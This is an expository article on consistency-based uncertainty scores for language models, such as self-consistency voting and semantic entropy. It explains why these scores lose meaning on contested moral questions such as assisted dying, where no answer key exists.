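# Consistency-Based Uncertainty Estimates on Moral Questions without an Answer Key

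## The two methods and the factual questions they were built for

Uncertainty estimation for a language model means attaching to each answer a number that measures how far a reader can rely on it. One family of methods gets this number by asking the model the same question many times and measuring how well the answers agree. Two popular methods in this family are self-consistency voting, which keeps the most common answer, and semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

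The researchers who devised the two methods worked mostly with arithmetic, trivia and reading comprehension, where every question has an answer key, a set of accepted correct answers that anyone can use to mark the model. Nobody has such a key for whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life, or whether eating meat is wrong. The methods still produce a number for those questions, but how useful it is depends on how the methods calculate it and what the researchers checked it against.

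### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens produced so far. The software then picks one token and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the software picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

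There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so repeated runs should give the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "No" 0.4, about four sampled runs in ten will open with "No". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the reasons that follow will tend to support "No". A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw.

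A sample is an answer drawn in a fresh run, with no memory of the other runs. Two samples for the same prompt differ because a random number generator produced different numbers. The model and the information available to it stay the same between runs. Forty samples are therefore forty draws from one fixed distribution, which makes them a poor analogue of forty people giving their opinions.

### The self-consistency vote

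Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the vote at Google. It goes like this:

1. Write a prompt that contains a few worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out before the answer (a "chain of thought"). For arithmetic they used eight.
2. Draw *m* samples. They drew 40.
3. Cut the final answer out of each sample. For arithmetic, this is the first number after the words "The answer is".
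4. Count, and return the answer *a* with the largest total Σ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*), where the term is 1 if sample *i* ended in *a* and 0 if it did not.

Step 3 discards the reasoning, which is used only to help the model reach an answer. In one of the paper's examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the model is asked how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40, which is wrong. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

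The method is based on the assumption that sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. This is reasonable for a sum, which has one right result and endless wrong ones. It is less reasonable for a yes-or-no question, where all mistakes lead to the same wrong answer.

The gains were large for the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% correct with greedy decoding to 74.4% with the vote, and a version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weak models gained less. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by its sample's probability made almost no difference (74.1% against 74.4% for PaLM), because the length-adjusted probabilities of the model's right and wrong solutions were nearly equal.

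These results are now dated. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) tested newer models and found that the gains levelled off after a few samples, and that in some configurations accuracy fell when the number of samples grew large. Voting helped models whose runs often disagreed, and current models disagree with themselves much less on problems of this kind.

A side result of the 2022 work has held up better. On GSM8K, the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues proposed using the vote as an uncertainty estimate, with low agreement indicating low confidence. They noted that the method works only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, and that extending it to free-form answers would require a good measure of whether two answers agree.

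### Semantic entropy

Entropy is a standard measure of spread. If *p* is the share of samples that gave a particular answer, then

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over the different answers. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Ask ten times for the capital of France. Ten answers of "Paris" give H = 0. Nine of "Paris" and one of "London" give 0.33, and a five–five split gives 0.69. Ten different cities give 2.30, the most that ten samples can reach.

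This works poorly for free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. This second figure is the semantic entropy, and it is clearly the better measure of how uncertain the answer is.

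The work lies in the merging. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a refined version in *Nature*, which runs as follows:

1. Draw the samples, ten of them, at temperature 1. Draw one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, close to greedy decoding. This extra answer is the one to mark as right or wrong.
2. Test pairs of samples for entailment in both directions. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" on its own implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence and follows from it.
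3. Form clusters. Take the samples one by one and compare each with a single member of every existing cluster. If the two imply each other, the sample joins that cluster; if it matches none, it starts its own.
4. Add up the probabilities of the samples in each cluster, and rescale the sums so that together they make 1.
5. Compute the entropy of those sums.

A second model does the entailment test. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small network that other researchers had trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To check its accuracy, they labelled 300 answers by hand, and DeBERTa was right on 92.7% of those from one dataset and 95.5% of those from the other. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt GPT-3.5 for the same three labels.

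Two-way entailment is sometimes too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm made two clusters, and the question looked uncertain although the answers were compatible. Farquhar and colleagues report this case and conclude that clustering takes context and judgement. In their test on biographies, GPT-4 often declined to answer, so they had to add a rule that set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

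Step 4 needs the token probabilities, and GPT-4 did not expose them when the *Nature* experiments ran. Hence a version that uses counts only, known as discrete semantic entropy. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, give it in one line. With *M* samples and |*Cᵢ*| of them in cluster *i*,

SE ≈ −Σ (|*Cᵢ*| / *M*) ln(|*Cᵢ*| / *M*).

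Ten samples that fall into clusters of six, three and one give an entropy of 0.90 nats. Computing it requires only the text of the answers, so it is the natural choice for a closed commercial model.

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) points out that the formula is the textbook "plugin" estimate of entropy, which has a known downward bias in small samples because it gives no weight to answers that didn't appear. An answer with a true share of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time.

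### What counted as success

The test for the vote was whether its answers matched the key more often than greedy answers did. An uncertainty score doesn't return an answer, so it needs a different test, which is usually whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones in confidence.

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, which for entropy means the lower score. If a model gets three questions right, with entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.69, and two wrong, with entropies of 0.50 and 0.90, there are six pairs. The right answer has the lower entropy in all of them except the pair of 0.69 (right) and 0.50 (wrong), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that orders every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC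 of 0.5 on average.

AUROC depends only on how entropy ranks the answers, so a high AUROC does not give the probability of error at an entropy of 0.50. Calculating AUROC also requires an answer key, because it compares pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

Using a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

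The *Nature* study was broader, testing six models on each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. To get enough mistakes to study, Farquhar and colleagues removed the background passages that came with some of the questions. GPT-4 marked each answer against the reference answer, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgement. Across the thirty combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

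The counts-only version performs nearly as well as the version with probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) re-ran both on the small model Falcon-7B. The counts-only version scored 0.779 on TriviaQA, against 0.791 with probabilities, and 0.711 on the arithmetic set, against 0.698.

On recent models, the advantage over simpler methods has mostly disappeared. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three sets of hard multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy with ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.741. Asking the model once for its answer and a percentage confidence gave 0.745 with about a tenth of the computation. Semantic entropy kept a small lead on another measure, accuracy on the answers that remain as the least certain ones are discarded (0.899 against 0.877).

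Even on questions with an answer key, how well semantic entropy works also depends on how hard the questions are. When Xia and colleagues tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy was among the best on TriviaQA and GSM8K. It was not among the best on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard, and discarding the questions with high entropy under the counts-only version did not improve accuracy there.

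Semantic entropy also detects only one kind of mistake. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. But if a model has picked up a misconception from its training data, it repeats the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and the entropy is 0, just as it is for a fact the model has right. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly in their *Nature* paper that the method does not help with such errors.

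### Three things "no ground truth" can mean

Papers on uncertainty often describe a method as needing no ground truth, meaning no answer key. Usually this means only that the method can run without one. For example, Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to pick out, without correct answers, the questions on which a model should learn to say "I don't know the answer". They still used the answer key to choose the entropy threshold and to check whether the training had worked.

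A question can lack an answer key for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for a consistency score.

Some questions have an answer that nobody has found yet, such as the function of a protein that no laboratory has studied. Farquhar and colleagues had these in mind when they asked for a method that would work on questions "to which humans might not know the answer". The model's response to such a question can still be right or wrong, and someone may be able to mark it in five years. We don't know whether a ranking that held on trivia will hold on these questions, but researchers can eventually check.

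Entropy can also be high because a question has several acceptable answers. If a model is asked for a good novel about the sea, ten samples may name ten different good novels, giving an entropy of 2.30 even though every answer is acceptable. Xia and colleagues class such cases as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or from language itself, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. The two are harder to separate in data than in theory. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that vague prompts, random decoding and ambiguous meanings all affect the same signal, especially where more than one answer is valid. A high score on such a question is therefore weak evidence of error.

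Finally, a question may have no factual answer, as is perhaps the case with whether coriander tastes nice. The entropy of ten samples would still measure how much the model's answers vary, but it could not estimate the chance that the model is wrong, because there is no fact for it to get wrong.

A contested moral question may belong to any of these, and people who disagree about the question often disagree about which one it belongs to. On assisted dying, a moral realist, who holds that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that there is a correct answer but we have not settled what it is. Someone else may hold that a decent society could permit it or forbid it, within limits. An anti-realist may deny that there is any fact about it. One person can also give different accounts of different moral questions, and may think that the wrongness of slavery is a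 fact but that there is a range of acceptable answers on how much to give to charity. If ten samples on assisted dying split six to four, the entropy is 0.67 on all of these views, and drawing more samples will not show which view is correct.

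## Deciding what the score should estimate

Suppose a model is asked twenty times, "May a doctor help a dying patient to end her life?" and answers yes 19 times and no once. The entropy is 0.20 nats, which is low. On a trivia question, that would be a reason to trust the answer. Assisted dying has no answer key, so it is unclear what quantity the 0.20 estimates. This quantity, the score's target, has at least four candidates.

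### Four possible targets

Most users would want the score to estimate the chance that an answer's verdict is correct. The verdict is the moral conclusion the answer commits to, such as "permissible", apart from its reasons. Measuring this chance requires moral questions with known answers. A researcher could take the questions on which about 95% of the samples agreed and count how often the majority verdict was right. But people disagree about the right answers to contested questions, so the count is possible only for easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. The researcher would have to guess whether the result carries over to hard ones.

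The score could instead estimate the model's own degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Measuring a credence by sampling would also require a reason to think that the frequencies of sampled answers reflect credences, and Keeling and Street know of no account of how they would.

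Predictability, the probability that asking again will produce the same verdict, is a less ambitious target. Measuring it requires only more samples drawn with the same prompt and settings. If the true shares of the two verdicts are 0.95 and 0.05, two fresh samples agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91. A researcher can estimate this probability from one batch of samples and check it against another without taking a view on assisted dying.

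Finally, the score could estimate how much people disagree. That requires surveying a specific population with the same question and answer options. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) includes 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with the distribution of verdicts that people gave. But an even split could come from two firmly opposed groups or from people who are mostly undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares people's and models' choices about who should receive a donor kidney, separates indecision within one person from disagreement between people. The human respondents were often undecided, while the models hardly ever were.

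A model can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. If it answers yes twenty times out of twenty on a question that splits the public evenly, its verdict is very predictable, but its entropy is a poor guide to public opinion. The twenty answers also don't show whether the verdict is correct.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) works out what entropy can estimate when a question may have more than one right answer. In one example, a patient asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the only right answer is insulin. If the patient asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers, though not equally likely.

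Their analysis uses two distributions over the possible answers. The model's distribution, p, is the one that sampling estimates. The other, p∗, is the proper distribution, which a perfect model would have. For the insulin question p∗ gives insulin a probability of 1. For the type 2 question it divides the probability among several drugs. Then

total uncertainty = H(p∗) + KL(p∗‖p).

The total is the cross-entropy, −Σ p∗ ln p. This is the average of −ln p over answers drawn from the proper distribution p∗, where p is the probability the model gives each answer. It is large when the model gives little probability to answers it ought to give.

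H(p∗), the entropy of the proper distribution, measures how plural the question itself is. It is the aleatoric uncertainty described in the previous section, and no improvement to the model will reduce it.

KL(p∗‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p∗ ln(p∗/p). It is zero if the model's distribution p matches the proper distribution p∗, and positive otherwise. Tomov and colleagues identify it with epistemic uncertainty, so this section treats it as the model's error.

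Semantic entropy is H(p), which does not appear in this equation. It is useful as an estimate of error only if it is related to the divergence.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

When exactly one answer is right, H(p∗) is zero and the divergence reduces to −ln p(right answer). If the model gives the right answer 95% of the time, its error is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In this case, high entropy always means error. If a question has two possible answers and an entropy of 0.50 nats, the larger share can be at most 0.80. The error is then at least −ln 0.80 = 0.22, even if the larger share belongs to the right answer. At the maximum entropy of 0.69 nats, the split is 50/50, and the error is 0.69 whichever answer is right. Tomov and colleagues prove the same kind of lower limit for any number of answers.

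Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. With a 95/5 split the error is 0.05 if the common answer is right and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 if the rare one is. The split itself is no help in telling which. However, a model that does well on average can't make many mistakes of size 3.00, because they would ruin the average. The theorem that expresses this is

Pr(error ≤ −ln γ, given low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × q).

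Here γ is the smallest share that the leading answer can have when entropy is below the chosen threshold, q is the proportion of questions below that threshold, and L is the model's average error over all questions. For example, a threshold of 0.20 nats gives a γ of 0.95. If 80% of questions fall below that threshold and L is 0.3, at least 87.5% of the low-entropy questions have a small error. If L is 1.5, the guaranteed share falls to 37.5%, and if L is 2.4 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

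The guarantee is therefore only as good as L, and calculating L requires an answer key, which researchers have for trivia but not for contested moral questions. Even if each of those moral questions has a single right answer, nobody can say whether a model's average error on them is 0.3 or 3.

### Why it fails when several answers may be right

If we don't assume a single right answer, entropy no longer indicates error. The table shows the error of two models on a yes-or-no question for different proper distributions. In every row, the model that splits 95/5 has an entropy of 0.20 and the model that splits 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69.

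| Proper distribution (yes/no) | H(p∗) | Error of a 95/5 model | Error of a 50/50 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0/100 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

No score that depends only on the model's answer distribution can get round this. Take any distribution p that a model might have over K possible answers. If the proper distribution is p itself, the error is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model gives least often, the error is at least ln K (0.69 for two answers), because that answer has a share of at most 1/K. Since p is the same in both cases, any score that depends only on p is the same too. This includes entropy, the winning share of a vote and the count of clusters. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of p more accurate.

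Asking several models does not solve the problem, because disagreement between them, which is a standard sign of error, can be high even when their pooled answers are right. Suppose three models each give the same answer every time, but a different one from the other two. Their disagreement is as large as it can be, yet if the proper distribution is an even three-way split, their pooled answers match it exactly.

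The difficulty comes from not knowing how plural the question is, not from plurality itself. If someone knew that the proper distribution was 50/50, they could calculate the error from p, and *low* entropy would be the bad sign, as the third row of the table shows. But people often disagree about how plural a moral question is. A model that splits evenly on assisted dying should worry someone who thinks there is one right answer, but not someone who thinks the reasons on each side balance.

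### The test on factual questions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which they could estimate p∗. They took two existing sets of factual questions with several accepted answers, reworded them where necessary to ask for just one, and counted the passages in English Wikipedia that state each accepted answer. They searched for passages containing both the answer and a keyword from the question, then used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an H(p∗) of about 1.1. The resulting datasets are MAQA∗, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA∗, with 2,553.

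They drew 30 samples per question from each of six models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and measured how well each uncertainty score ranked the questions by error. Like the AUROC, this measure is a probability, in this case that the question with the larger error of two also has the higher score, and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, but 0.52–0.59 on MAQA∗ and 0.57–0.67 on AmbigQA∗. Disagreement between three models fell further, from 0.85–0.87 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on MAQA∗. AmbigQA∗ is the less demanding test because p∗ puts nearly all its weight on one answer for many of its questions. On the most plural questions, some scores ranked the questions worse than chance, so higher entropy went with smaller error.

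The contrast was sharper in larger models. The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA∗ between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The suggested explanation is that a small model often hasn't learned any of the accepted answers and guesses, so its high entropy does come from a lack of knowledge. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the trend gives no reason to expect better results from large ones. Another problem was that the versions tuned to follow instructions had entropy close to zero on most questions, including those with several accepted answers.

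The Wikipedia counts are the weakest part of the experiment. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally correct, and it's hard to see why a model should name them in the proportions 31 to 32 to 25. A model that says "oxygen" thirty times out of thirty never makes a mistake, yet its divergence from p∗ is about 2.2 nats (using the probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign to answers a model never gave). A model that gave the only right answer to a trivia question in 11% of its samples would have the same divergence. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts on two other collections of text and got similar results, but this doesn't show that the counts are the right standard, only that they are stable.

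### Marking any acceptable answer as right

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a more forgiving standard in *Why Don't You Know?*, counting any accepted answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one for each of three sources of uncertainty. The first question in each set has a single answer, so a model can only be uncertain through lack of knowledge. The second has several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, as in a question about the main language of "that region". A system should look the answer up or abstain when it lacks knowledge, may do better to list the answers when there are several, and should ask the user to clarify when the question is unclear.

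Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It tracks how fast accuracy improves as one discards the most uncertain answers, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. For semantic entropy, the results on three models were:

| Model | One answer | Several answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
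| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Goloburda and colleagues conclude that uncertainty methods in general get worse or become misleading when other sources of uncertainty are present. For semantic entropy on questions with several answers, this is true of one of their three models. Performance fell much further on MAQA∗, probably at least partly because the target was different. A model that always says "oxygen" is fully correct by Goloburda and colleagues' measure but far from correct on MAQA∗. Semantic entropy seems to keep some value for predicting whether an answer is one of the acceptable ones, but to lose nearly all of it for predicting whether a model's whole spread of answers is right.

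Unclear questions were a bigger problem, mainly because the models failed to detect them. They asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and otherwise picked one reading and answered it. Moral questions are often unclear in the same way. For example, "Is it wrong to lie to her?" can't be answered sensibly until we know who she is and what the lie is about.

This kind of uncertainty has a partial remedy. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, have a language model write several clarified versions of a question and then sample answers to each. For example, "Who has won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players. If the answers are always the Yankees on one reading and always Yogi Berra on the other, all the variation is between readings, and the method attributes it to the question. It attributes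 any variation within a reading to the model's ignorance. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the list of possible readings, without using answers. Either method could reveal what is missing from the question about the lie. But if somebody spells out every detail of an assisted-dying case and the sampled answers still disagree, the method of Walha and colleagues attributes all the disagreement to the model's ignorance, which assumes that the case has one right answer.

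Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that uncertainty scores predict errors better when one also knows which questions have several plausible answers. This is hard to tell from scores computed on the samples. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54 on AmbigQA. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. These questions are perhaps the closest in this literature to moral controversies. The model's internal activations did somewhat better, with AUROCs of up to 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.60 on the yes-or-no questions.

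A model could also state the plurality directly. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompting for a distribution instead of an answer, such as "80% sunny, 15% cloudy, 5% rainy". The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because the stated figures contain information that the frequencies of sampled verdicts don't. Checking the figures' accuracy still requires p∗.

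### The charge that it is only clustering

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that most uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. It compares semantic entropy to the silhouette coefficient, a statistic that is high when the points in each group lie close together and far from other groups. Low entropy doesn't show that the answer is true, just as a high coefficient doesn't show that the groups correspond to anything real.

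Two of the methods picked out largely different questions in one test, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions called QASC, Chen and colleagues compared two lists: the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, and the 10% in which the model had least confidence when asked whether its own answer was true. Of the questions on either list, 8% were on both. At that rate, two lists of 100 drawn from 1,000 questions would share about 15, compared with about 10 if the lists were random.

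Chen and colleagues reply to several objections, two of which bear on ethics. The first is that uncertainty is supposed to measure belief, so a model with a firm false belief *should* get a confident score. They answer that such a score is useless as a safeguard. This seems right for medical facts, but for moral verdicts it assumes there is a correct answer, which not everyone accepts. The second objection is that many tasks have no ground truth. They respond that even open-ended answers contain checkable claims, such as whether a cited court case exists or a dose is safe. Moral answers contain such claims too, for instance about how often the safeguards in assisted-dying laws fail, but we can't look up whether those facts make assisted dying permissible.

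Chen and colleagues also want every method to pass tests on code and mathematics, where an answer key exists, before anyone applies it to open-ended questions. That is a reasonable first requirement, but meeting it wouldn't show much about how well a method works on moral questions. Semantic entropy, for example, did well on TriviaQA but was close to chance on MAQA∗.

The natural defence appeals to the assumption behind the self-consistency vote: if right answers agree and wrong ones scatter, a clustering method can still predict errors. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into something testable. They stated it in three versions:

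- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- A correct answer is more similar to the other samples in general than an incorrect answer is.

Only the last version is of practical use, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which samples are correct. They drew 30 samples per question on eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarising and writing database queries, and measured similarity mostly by shared words. All three versions held on average in all eight datasets. They used a sample's average similarity to the others as its confidence score, and got AUROCs of 0.85 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on a set of database queries. So Chen and colleagues may be right about the mechanism even if it has little effect on average performance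 on tasks like these, though some wrong answers still get high confidence scores.

The defence doesn't extend easily to moral verdicts. For database queries, the hypothesis held less strongly for a model with extra training on the task, perhaps because its mistakes were less varied. Xiao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a property of both the dataset and the model. On a yes-or-no question, all mistakes coincide, so the hypothesis amounts to the claim that the majority verdict is right, but the score was supposed to help us find out whether it is. Suppose 20 of 30 samples are yes and 10 are no. Each yes agrees with 19 of the 29 other samples, and each no with 9, so the practical version of the hypothesis holds for this question only if yes is correct. Testing the hypothesis also requires a set of correct answers for every question.

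### What could play the part of p∗ in ethics

In the experiment on factual questions, the original datasets already listed the correct answers, and the Wikipedia counts only set how much weight each one got. Nobody has such a list for contested moral questions, so frequencies in text would also have to determine which verdicts are correct. Common opinion, or at least the opinion of people who write, would become the standard of right and wrong. If someone had built p∗ this way from English books printed in 1700, a model that condemned slavery every time would probably have had a large error.

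Tomov and colleagues use text frequencies because an ideal model with unlimited data would converge on the distribution of its training text, so this is a standard that training can reach. That distribution may be a fair account of what a language model learns, but it would be a poor account of what is morally right, and they don't offer it as one.

A moral realist could say that p∗ puts all its weight on one true verdict, in which case the theorems for single-answer questions apply. High entropy is then definitely a bad sign, and low entropy is a good one if the model's moral judgement is sound on average, which the realist would have to establish in some other way. Someone who is 80% sure that the majority verdict of a 95/5 model is right can calculate an expected error of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.64. But the 80% is that person's own judgement of the case, and the entropy provides no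 evidence for it.

Another view is that several verdicts are acceptable. This doesn't yield a p∗ directly, because a good adviser has no reason to recommend the acceptable options in fixed proportions. A more natural measure of error is the share of samples outside the acceptable set. Suppose the verdicts on assisted dying are that the law should permit it (60% of samples), forbid it (35%) or oblige doctors to provide it (5%), and that only the first two are acceptable. The entropy is 0.82, which is fairly high for three options, though only 5% of samples are unacceptable. A model that always picked the third verdict would have an entropy of zero and be wrong every time. To use this measure, someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and people who disagree about assisted dying will tend to disagree about that too.

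The distribution of human opinion is the only candidate that a researcher can go out and measure. If the public splits evenly, a model that splits 95/5 has a divergence of 0.83, which means its answers misrepresent what the public thinks. That is a fault in a model whose job is to report opinion, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is mistaken, since majorities have been wrong before. The figure also depends heavily on whose opinion is measured. Against a country that splits 90/10, the same model's divergence is only 0.02.

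The remaining possibility is that p∗ does not exist for some or all moral questions. In that case the divergence is undefined, and the split into two kinds of uncertainty is meaningless. The entropy H(p) is still well defined because it depends only on the model, and it describes how predictable the verdict is. Predictability can matter in practice whatever one thinks about moral truth. If a hospital's advice service approves one patient's request and turns down the same request from the next, that is a problem even if neither verdict is wrong.

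## Wording the question in more than one way

Different patients would phrase such a request differently, but a consistency score is usually based on a single phrasing. Suppose a model answers "no" in all twenty runs of "Do you approve of a doctor helping this patient to die?", for an entropy of zero. The model may disapprove, or it may tend to answer "no" whatever the question, in which case it would also answer "no" twenty times to "Do you oppose it?" Another thousand runs of the same question can't distinguish between these explanations, because the score only measures how answers vary between runs with the same wording.

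Factual questions have the same problem. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, describe models that give a confident wrong answer to one question and a confident right answer to a variant that requires the same fact. To fix this, they start copies of the model from different variants and have the copies compare answers over several rounds. The method assumes that a model that knows a fact has one true distribution over answers, which phrasing obscures. A model may not have a single underlying verdict on a moral question such as assisted dying.

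Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much variation in moral judgments resampling misses. Ten models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, rated the same acts in 24 rating formats, several times per format. In the median configuration, chance variation between repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the variance across formats, and the formats accounted for the rest.

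### Splitting the entropy

The standard repair is to ask in several equivalent ways and average. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked it out for MoralChoice, their set of 680 moral dilemmas and 687 easy cases. Each item describes a situation and two possible actions, such as helping or refusing to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. For each dilemma they did the following:

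1. Write the question in three ways. The model has to pick a letter (A or B), repeat the action it prefers, or say yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other.
2. Reverse the order of the actions in each, which makes six forms.
3. Draw ten samples for each form at temperature 1 and record which action each sample chooses.
4. Average the six distributions, giving every form the same weight.

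Write p_z for the distribution of verdicts under wording z, and p̄ for the average over wordings. The entropy of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_z) + average of KL(p_z‖p̄).

The average of H(p_z) is the within-wording spread. Resampling one prompt estimates only one term of that average. The average divergence is the between-wording spread, which is zero if all wordings give the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The KL divergence needs no answer key because it compares the model's own distributions with each other rather than with a correct one.

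Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.10 under four wordings of a question. The pooled probability is 0.76, and the pooled entropy is 0.55 nats. The entropy is 0.098 for each of the first three wordings and 0.325 for the fourth, so the average entropy within wordings is 0.15. The remaining 0.40 comes from differences between wordings. A second model that answers "wrong" 76% of the time under every wording has the same pooled entropy, but all of it lies within wordings, so resampling any one prompt would reveal it. A researcher who tested the first model with only one of the four wordings, chosen at random, would have a 75% chance of picking one that makes the model look almost certain.

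The result depends on how much weight each wording gets. If half the users ask the question in the odd way, the pooled probability falls to 0.54 and the pooled entropy rises to 0.69, almost the maximum. Scherrer and colleagues point out that there is no natural distribution over question forms, since that would require a model of how people ask. They leave the choice to the analyst, so equal weights are a convention.

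The split turned out to be useful on the easy cases. Several of the smallest of the 28 models had high pooled entropy even when one action was clearly better. For OpenAI's small models, most of it came from disagreement between forms, such as a change of answer when the options swapped places. Google's and BigScience's small models were uncertain under every form. (The thresholds that Scherrer and colleagues used are in bits. Their 0.7 for an 80/20 split corresponds to 0.50 nats.)

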